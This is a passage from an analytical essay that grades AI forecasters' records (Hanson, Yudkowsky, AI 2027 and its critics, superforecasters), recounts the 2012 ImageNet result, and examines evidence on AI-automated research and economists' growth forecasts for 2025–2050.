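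1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, or about equally well if Cyc counts for a lot. The score of three to two means nothing in itself, since one person has to win at least three of five disagreements. Two of Hanson's wins, on sharing knowledge and on sharing improvements, are nearly the same prediction. The verdict depends mainly on how much weight the computing prediction gets. It deserves a lot, because an AI that needs a warehouse full of chips cannot take off unnoticed in a basement.

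Other predictions were too vague to grade. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge counts for little. But language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view that such knowledge matters a great deal. Yudkowsky also later said he had argued in the debate that AI would generalise widely, and that the language model GPT-3 generalised even more widely than he had argued. 1a3orn searched the text of the debate for that argument and could not find it. In a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a reader compared this to astrology, the skill of writing sentences that later look like correct predictions.

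1a3orn thought the results supported Hanson's rule of relying on concepts that have already predicted something. Hanson's forecast that designs would converge came from ordinary economics, while Yudkowsky drew his views about computing power partly from human evolution. That is some support for the rule, but Hanson's mistake about Cyc also came from trusting experience, namely that of its founder, an established AI researcher.

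### Grades that later events have changed

The grades on Cyc and computing power are more certain now than in 2023, and Cyc should probably count for more than 1a3orn allowed. Hanson had also predicted that AI could use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Companies have since built language models in roughly that way, with further training by trial and error. In July 2025, such models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

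Yudkowsky had also said that an AI could hardly match people at a job like biological research unless it could learn many other jobs. In 2023 no AI could plan over long periods, so 1a3orn left this claim undecided. The agents that companies now use for programming and research are general-purpose models, which supports Yudkowsky's claim.

Hanson's prediction about sharing held up better than Yudkowsky's, but companies now hide improvements that their rivals could easily use. In November 2026 Anthropic withheld the most important evidence in an outside report on its research speed, partly because that evidence could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One company could therefore still pull ahead, though not for the reason Yudkowsky gave. With these adjustments, the two men's records look about equally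 good.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel worried that people were adopting this view only because Yudkowsky held it. He argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

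Two of Garfinkel's six examples were plain misses. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The third example came from the 2008 debate, where Yudkowsky thought it plausible that an AI could multiply economic output by 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Yudkowsky's reasons included the small size of the human genome (less than a gigabyte) and the large gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees. Garfinkel considered this far too little support for such an extreme claim. He also complained that Yudkowsky had treated unfinished arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive, had relied on a theorem about rational choice that may have little relevance to real AI systems, and had never publicly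 taken his misses into account.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Critics did not think this excused the selection. One pointed out that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002 but still defended his later arguments, so listing the later ones as errors showed only that Garfinkel disagreed with him. The 2001 forecast had also included the words "only a guess". Yudkowsky had already made fun of his 1999 predictions in a published dialogue, despite the complaint that he never acknowledged his failed predictions. Another critic objected to questioning Yudkowsky's credibility when he had set out his arguments at length for anyone to refute.

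That last objection requires too much of most readers. In his later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel says that if he had ten hours to form a view about some use of nanotechnology, he would want to know what people who had already studied the question believed, rather than spend the time learning chemistry. He would therefore need some idea of how reliable those people were.

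The selection of examples is a more serious problem, because a list of misses is evidence of poor judgement only if most people who have published bold predictions for 25 years would have a shorter list. Garfinkel replied that few people in their early twenties decide that a technology is about to kill everyone and found an organisation to deal with it, so this was not like citing somebody's school essay. He also said he had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old papers and mailing lists, and had then used the examples that came to mind. He regretted not saying this in the essay, and accepted that it had not done enough to support its main conclusion.

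The AI researcher Richard Ngo told Garfinkel that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that people with cleaner records have mostly never made a big claim. Ngo would defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously, but much less about exact probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was original, but thought the important question by 2022 was whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. He added that being early can be a sign of overconfidence, since one way to reach a conclusion before everyone else is to need less evidence for it.

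Their positions are closer than they sound, since both imply that Yudkowsky's record is a good reason for an expert to read his argument about takeoff, but not for anyone to share his confidence in it.

### AI 2027 and its authors' credentials

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation depends on "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about the future of AI that he published in 2021. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. However, AI propaganda has clearly been less effective than the story suggested. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the story was published. He left in 2024, and his dispute with the company became public soon afterwards.

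In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published the sequel, *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how a fictional company automates its programming and then its research, leading to superintelligence within 2027. They listed their earlier forecasting successes among the grounds for the scenario. One co-author, Eli Lifland, is a superforecaster who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

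Unlike a professorship, these credentials are about forecasting, and a stranger can check them. But Kokotajlo's earlier successful forecasts covered years when AI did very little AI research, so they did not test his ideas about what happens when AI does most of it.

### A physicist checks the model

The scenario came with a computer model that forecast when AI would match the best human programmers. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the critique that Cowen later praised. Titotal worked on it in spare time and claimed no expertise in AI.

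One version of the model used the "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a human programmer an hour. The modellers started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. On the curve that is bound to reach infinity, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

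4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. On this curve, an AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the median date for superhuman programming moved out to 2035, but the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026.

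As titotal acknowledged, a curve like this can be a fair approximation for a few years, but the modellers still needed evidence for choosing it over other curves. One of their arguments was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. This would make progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The original model also treated the 10% as exactly known, but Lifland had corrected this by the time the critique appeared.

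The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique's substance, but in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* he thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data. Later data have supported the modellers on one point, the recent faster growth. METR's long-run trend was a doubling every seven months, and titotal suspected that the speed-up might be a blip, but it continued. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at four to four and a half months.

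The doubts titotal raised about the shape of the curve have held up better. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". One was that people strongly disagreed about how far the trend should bend upwards, which could lead to vastly different predictions.

The critic, titotal, had no more standing in AI than Yudkowsky had in 2009, but had read the code and could point to the faulty steps. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. Their exchange led to several specific corrections within weeks, whereas Yudkowsky and the AAAI panel never communicated.

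### How the scenario stands in late 2026

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the best AI solved 85% of the problems in a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real leaders were within about two months of one another, much as Hanson would have expected.

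Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 came true, though the graders admitted that some had been easy. They also reported that one of their original graphs had plotted the wrong curve. Time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model implied.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which respondents expected AI to score 88% on the same programming test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. Their forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure.

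After publishing the scenario, its authors moved their dates back. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed the most cautious of the original estimates, notes that by January 2026 Lifland's median estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Both shortened their estimates again in April.

On 5 November, METR reported on the research pace at Anthropic, where four of its staff had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's entire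 research staff to arrive in 2027. Lifland's median for this harder milestone was more than four years earlier than his January median for the easier one.

A forecast that moves this far in ten months is not very precise. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. If METR is right, the original scenario was a better guide to research speed in late 2026 than its later revisions. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

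The scenario's forecast looks much less accurate for the length of tasks AI can do alone. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. With an 80% success rate, AI completed real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that the original scenario's estimate of real-world task length was more than a hundred times too high. If task length doubles every four months, that would put AI more than two years behind schedule, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

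Part of the gap comes from METR's method, which times generally skilled programmers on tasks that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. AI 2027 had warned that real work could differ from the benchmark, but that explains only part of the hundredfold gap. METR's and Naam's findings can both be true, because AI that completes thousands of short tasks can speed up research while people still decide what to do next. It is also uncertain how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

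### How the experts did

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had failed to bring superforecasters and experts to agreement on AI, also included questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

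| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the ratios between the columns gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, which is too high because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If the four results count as a single surprise, the odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

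Yudkowsky, the outsider, did better than the superforecasters on the Olympiad question. In a public exchange with Paul Christiano some months before the tournament, he put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 16% or more, while Christiano put it at 8%. One question cannot establish much about any forecaster, and Yudkowsky still thought a gold medal unlikely, but he gave it about seven times the probability that the superforecasters did.

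The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters typically did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

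These misses weaken any argument that a slow takeoff is likely because superforecasters think so, but they do not show that the more worried participants were right. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

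### Why a good record says little about takeoff

Nobody has yet made a takeoff forecast that has been resolved. A forecaster predicting when AI will pass a mathematics test needs to know about computing power, data and money, and can often do well by extending a trend. Predicting a takeoff requires knowing how fast research goes once AI does most of it, and there are no past examples. A perfect record built on extending a trend can also end suddenly, as it would have for someone predicting the neutron count in Fermi's reactor, which levelled off after every pull of the control rod except the last.

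Some skill at predicting AI capabilities may carry over to predicting takeoff, but a good record is then only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about takeoff. In an invented example, half of all forecasters are skilled at predicting capabilities, and a good record raises the probability that a particular forecaster is skilled to 80%. If skilled forecasters are right about takeoff 60% of the time and the others 50%, the good record raises the chance that this forecaster is right about takeoff from 55% to 58%. The gain stays small unless skill at predicting capabilities is a strong guide to skill at predicting takeoff, and the tournament provides no evidence that it is.

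AI 2027's predictions about research speed are more relevant than benchmark scores because they concern Good's loop directly. But a 1.7-fold acceleration does not show whether the loop can sustain itself, because a loop too weak to do so would also speed up research for a while as AI took over more of the work.

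## What demonstrations have settled: neural networks in 2012 and AI research by AI

A technical dispute can also end when somebody builds what the critics doubted would work. Three researchers at the University of Toronto did this in 2012 with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Experts who had resisted the arguments for neural networks for decades changed their methods within about two years.

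### The ImageNet contest

Yann LeCun trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, but by the 2000s most computer vision researchers had stopped using neural networks. Instead, engineers usually wrote rules for picking out edges and textures, and a simpler learning method sorted the images by those features. The simpler method was mathematically guaranteed to find its best settings, whereas a neural network might get stuck on poor ones. In early 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from the field's main conference, telling the organiser that he could not answer the reviews without insulting the reviewers. The network in that paper had set records on two standard tests.

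ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009. In its annual contest, a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. It had five guesses for each photograph, and an error meant all five were wrong. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the Toronto team's neural network got 15.3%, while the runner-up got 26.2%.

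In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with 60 million adjustable numbers and five layers that scan the image for patterns. They trained it in about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Most entrants in the 2013 ImageNet contest used similar networks. By 2014 nearly all did, and the winning error rate had fallen to 6.7%.

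Hinton's reputation cannot explain much of this, since LeCun's had not kept his paper from being rejected. The contest's organisers kept the answers secret and scored every entry the same way, so nobody could accuse the team of choosing a flattering test. With 100,000 test photographs, luck could account for a few tenths of a percentage point, but not for eleven points. Anyone who still doubted the result could download the team's code and run it on hardware that cost about $1,000.

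Sceptics could also name the next test, which was whether the result would carry over to the harder problem of finding and outlining each object in a cluttered scene. People argued about this at the contest's workshop. Ross Girshick and his colleagues at Berkeley tried the harder problem the following year, and their network beat the previous best score on a standard benchmark by more than 30%.

The demonstration settled a narrow question. Someone could accept it completely and still doubt that neural networks would ever learn to write an essay.

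### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio became worried about where that work was leading, mainly because of language models.

Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. One of Google's models could explain why a joke was funny. Chatbots also knew far more than any one person, although they had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Thousands of copies of a network can each learn something different and then pool what they learn, which people cannot do.

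Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years without acting on them. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes. Over the next few months he came to think that human-level AI, which he had expected to take decades or even centuries, might be only years away.

In both cases, a working system persuaded an expert whom arguments had not. Selman recalled a similar change among AI researchers once machines could see and hear. But LeCun used the same chatbots and was not alarmed, and there was no agreed test of the language models that could decide between him and his two colleagues. The models were also evidence mainly about how soon human-level AI might arrive. Of Hinton's reasons, only the one about copies pooling what they learn has much to do with how fast AI would improve after that.

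### An investor's question

In 2008, Hanson asked what could count as evidence of a takeoff before it happened. In "Fund UberTool?", the first chapter of his debate volume with Yudkowsky, he imagines a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm says it has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, using each better version to build the next, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson grants that even a tiny chance of such a profit might justify the investment, but asks what would convince the investor that the firm had that chance.

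Yudkowsky replied that the firm would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of human brains or industry, and that he would distrust it if it talked about return on investment. This answer would be of little use to an investor, since founders often believe their product is that important.

Hanson's own follow-up, about the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, is more useful. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse most of them had seen, along with linked documents and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson points out that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

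Hanson doesn't set this out as a formal test, but it suggests that the investor should check how much faster UberTool's toolmakers have become at improving their own tools. The quality of the firm's products is poor evidence, because Engelbart's were superb. Karnofsky's request to the Singularity Institute for achievements that outsiders could check was less specific than this test, since a patent or a commercial product would have satisfied him.

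Today's AI companies do much better on this measure than Engelbart did, if METR is right that research at Anthropic is going about twice as fast as in earlier years. Hanson explained Engelbart's failure by arguing that better tools take a large community, but an AI company may be able to run such a community on its own computers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million of them, with a central estimate of 20 million. They get the central estimate by dividing the ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 that a model uses on a researcher's daily work. However, 20 million copies of the same model would probably have many of the same ideas.

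### How well AI does AI research

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI has also begun to make some research decisions well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which an Anthropic model made better choices than the company's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

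The most careful measurement of this kind of judgement comes from outside the large companies. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to separate it from coding skill. They gave every participant a fixed research problem and an AI assistant that did all the programming and was the same in every attempt. The participant could only describe experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Each attempt could use one H100, a common AI chip, for up to 40 hours over five days.

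Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight problems secret so that no model can learn the answers, but they published a similar problem that they did not use. The task is to select the best 500 million tokens of text for training a small language model from a messy collection of about five billion tokens in nine languages, including Mandarin and Zulu.

For comparison, they recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid each to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts tried each problem, and only the best human attempt counted. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach some score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with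 $9,123 for an expert's.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, so the latest models reach a good result much faster than their predecessors. But the quality of the best models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

TasteVal is a weaker demonstration than the ImageNet contest. Outsiders cannot repeat it without access to the problems, and the lower end of the confidence interval is only slightly better than the best human. The problems also come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with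 could see the rule.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system check 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. None had a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the problems may not have required inventing anything.

TasteVal leaves out another part of research, choosing which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between paired proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

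### Why good research is not enough

If AI eventually does all of this as well as the best people, whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose that the number of chips stays fixed and that software twice as good does research twice as fast.

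If r is 1.2, doubling the quality requires 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much total research. Afterwards the AI works twice as fast, but the total it has to add to is 1.78 times as large. The growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2/1.78, or 1.12, and the next doubling takes about 11% less time. If r is 0.8, the total has to become 2.38 times as large. The growth rate is multiplied by 0.84, and the next doubling takes about 19% more time. In general, each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by

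2 / 2^(1/r) = 2^((r − 1)/r)

which is greater than 1 only when r is.

The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent progress from software alone.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.5 months | 2.8 months | 1.6 months | 28 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
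| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 21 months | 111 months |

With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months. Physical limits make that impossible, so r would eventually have to fall below 1.

If a new model is ten times as efficient at research, every time in the table falls to a tenth, but the ratio between one doubling time and the next stays the same. A very good score on TasteVal is therefore compatible with any of the three rows. Even a weak loop could look like a takeoff for a while. With r at 0.8 and research ten times as efficient, software would become a thousand times better in about 11 months, although each doubling would take longer than the last. Because r describes only software, economists can accept that AI may reach such abilities and still deny that the economy would grow explosively.

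### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models was entirely above 1, but the widest range ran from 0.38 to 2.7. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Their calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.6. This is hard to believe because, as they warn, extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If the pace only doubles, as in the table, the same average r implies that progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster.

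The data behind these estimates are poor, as Ho and Whitfill stress. Today's language models rely on a technique that came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers about language misses some of the research that improved them. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period, and if some of the apparent progress in software was due to bigger computers, r is lower than the estimates suggest.

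Experiments are the biggest source of doubt. A company can run more AI researchers as its software becomes more efficient, but they all have to test their ideas on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that research output depends about two-thirds on computing power and one-third on researchers. If so, doubling the researchers would raise output by only 26%, and all their estimates of r would fall to a third of their value, below 1. Where r had been 1.2, each doubling would take about 41% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time.

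Even this assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if researchers are poor substitutes for experiments, software can explode only if it would have done so with a constant number of human researchers. If researchers are good substitutes, an explosion is at least possible. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which is true from AI companies' past spending, but the results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and his co-authors.

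Better taste would ease this bottleneck, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. The rise in TasteVal's multiplier is therefore more informative than its current level. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the rise into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better taste alone would make progress ever faster went from 51% to 88%. In the model by Cunningham and his co-authors, the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range if the company were fully automated, but over at most half of that range if a third of the research budget still went to people. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because they rest on the assumption that skill on single-chip problems carries over to projects that use many thousands of chips.

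People might also remain necessary for some tasks. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of an AI, but extra copies don't help with tasks the AI can't do. While people are still needed for those tasks, research can speed up only as fast as AI takes them over.

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of old data will add little, and they want experiments instead. A company could give research teams computing budgets at random and see how much each team discovers. Researchers could also check how often an improvement found on a small model still works on a large one, but the final check requires a training run that only a few companies can afford. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and his co-authors suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice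 the computing power, and with both.

### The cost of waiting for proof

The equivalent of the ImageNet result would be a company whose AI did all the research and whose software kept doubling in less and less time, but by then the takeoff would already have started.

It would also be hard to recognise at first. In the table, the first two doublings take 8.5 months if r is 1.2 and 9.9 months if r is 0.8. Outsiders cannot measure software progress precisely enough to detect that difference of about six weeks. Estimates of the yearly reduction in the computing power AI needs for the same result range from a factor of three to a factor of ten. The difference would be clear after four doublings, which take 15 months if r is 1.2 and 24 months if r is 0.8, but by then the software would be 16 times better than at the start.

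Chan and colleagues argue that governments therefore have to prepare before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. A sceptic can fairly answer that safeguards have drawbacks and that r may well be below 1. Chan and colleagues accept that badly designed powers could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

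This objection is strong against powers to halt research but much weaker against their first proposal, that companies report how much of their research AI does and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI. With those figures for several generations of models, outsiders could estimate, while people still did part of the work, whether the feedback loop was getting stronger. UberTool's investor would have asked for much the same records.

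## Economists take up the question, 2025–2026

In 2021 Davidson asked economists for their opinions of explosive growth. By 2026 economists were writing about AI and growth on their own initiative, and sixteen Nobel laureates had signed an open letter on the subject. Many economists now accept that AI may soon do most of what people do, but very few expect this to lead to growth of 30% a year.

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) point out that AI insiders commonly predict double-digit rates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has mentioned 10% to 15% a year, and Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, allows for 30% or more. An Anthropic researcher has advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take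 to mean growth of 100% a year.

### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

The best-known low estimate came from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. He asked how much cheaper AI would make the tasks that Americans already do at work. As Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* explains, he took about a fifth of those tasks to be exposed to AI, and thought companies could profitably automate only about a quarter of the exposed ones soon. With his more exact figures, the share of tasks that AI would take over is

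20% × 23% ≈ 4.6%

He expected AI to save about 14.4% of the cost of each such task, so productivity would rise by

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs looked at the same technology and projected a gain of 1.5 points a year.

Later AI has made all three of Acemoglu's inputs out of date. The 20% came from a study of what GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could help with. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a separate system for each task, but one general model can now do thousands of tasks. The savings came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people with writing and customer support. By August 2026 AI was completing a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, which saves far more labour than a helpful chatbot does. In *The economic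 alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise low estimates in general for considering only recent models such as GPT-4 and ignoring future ones.

Suppose instead that AI can do 60% of tasks, that companies automate half of those, and that they save 80% of the labour cost on the tasks they automate. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so productivity would rise by about 13% over the decade, or 1.2 points a year. That is nearly twenty times Acemoglu's figure but still far from explosive growth, which his method cannot produce. Even if AI did every task at no cost, the same calculation would give a gain of about 53% over ten years, or 4.4% a year. The method counts the savings on today's tasks once, and leaves out AI that speeds up research and machines that build more machines. His estimate was reasonable for the chatbots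 of 2023, but it is not evidence against Davidson's loop.

Productivity statistics have not settled the matter either. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, US labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. But the pattern across industries looks more like companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic than the effect of a new technology.

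### What economists forecast if AI progress is rapid

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists a better question by specifying how capable AI would become. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours to complete on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Davidson's report, funded the survey.

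Participants first estimated the probabilities of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave the slow scenario 39% on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

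The table gives the median forecasts of annual US growth. It combines the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

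The US economy had been growing at about 2.4% a year, so the economists expected AI to make little difference overall. Even in the rapid scenario, they forecast growth below the 1951–1973 average of about 4%. They expected a bigger change in the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one, which is now about 62%. Their median forecast for 2050 was 58.3%, or 55% if AI progress is rapid. Karger and his colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline in the rapid scenario to AI, which comes to about ten million jobs.

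These medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. For the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth would be between 1% and 7%. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, but no group's median was close to 30%.

The economists also had to explain their answers in writing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, lists the reasons they gave most often. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration will slow growth at the same time. Some economists added that very rapid progress could cause unrest or war, or lead so many people to stop working that output falls.

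Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030, when the rapid scenario would have only just arrived, but a much weaker reason to expect it in the late 2040s. By then companies would have had 15 to 20 years to adopt machines that do most work as cheaply as people, yet the economists' median growth forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. They may expect obstacles that last much longer than the usual delays, or they may not have fully imagined the scenario. Karger and his colleagues suggest that participants may instead have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

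The sample is also a concern, because only about 3% of invited experts finished the survey and just two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous ones. The survey therefore shows what mostly less prominent economists thought after a day's work. That is still far more informative than what was available ten years earlier, when the profession was silent on the question.

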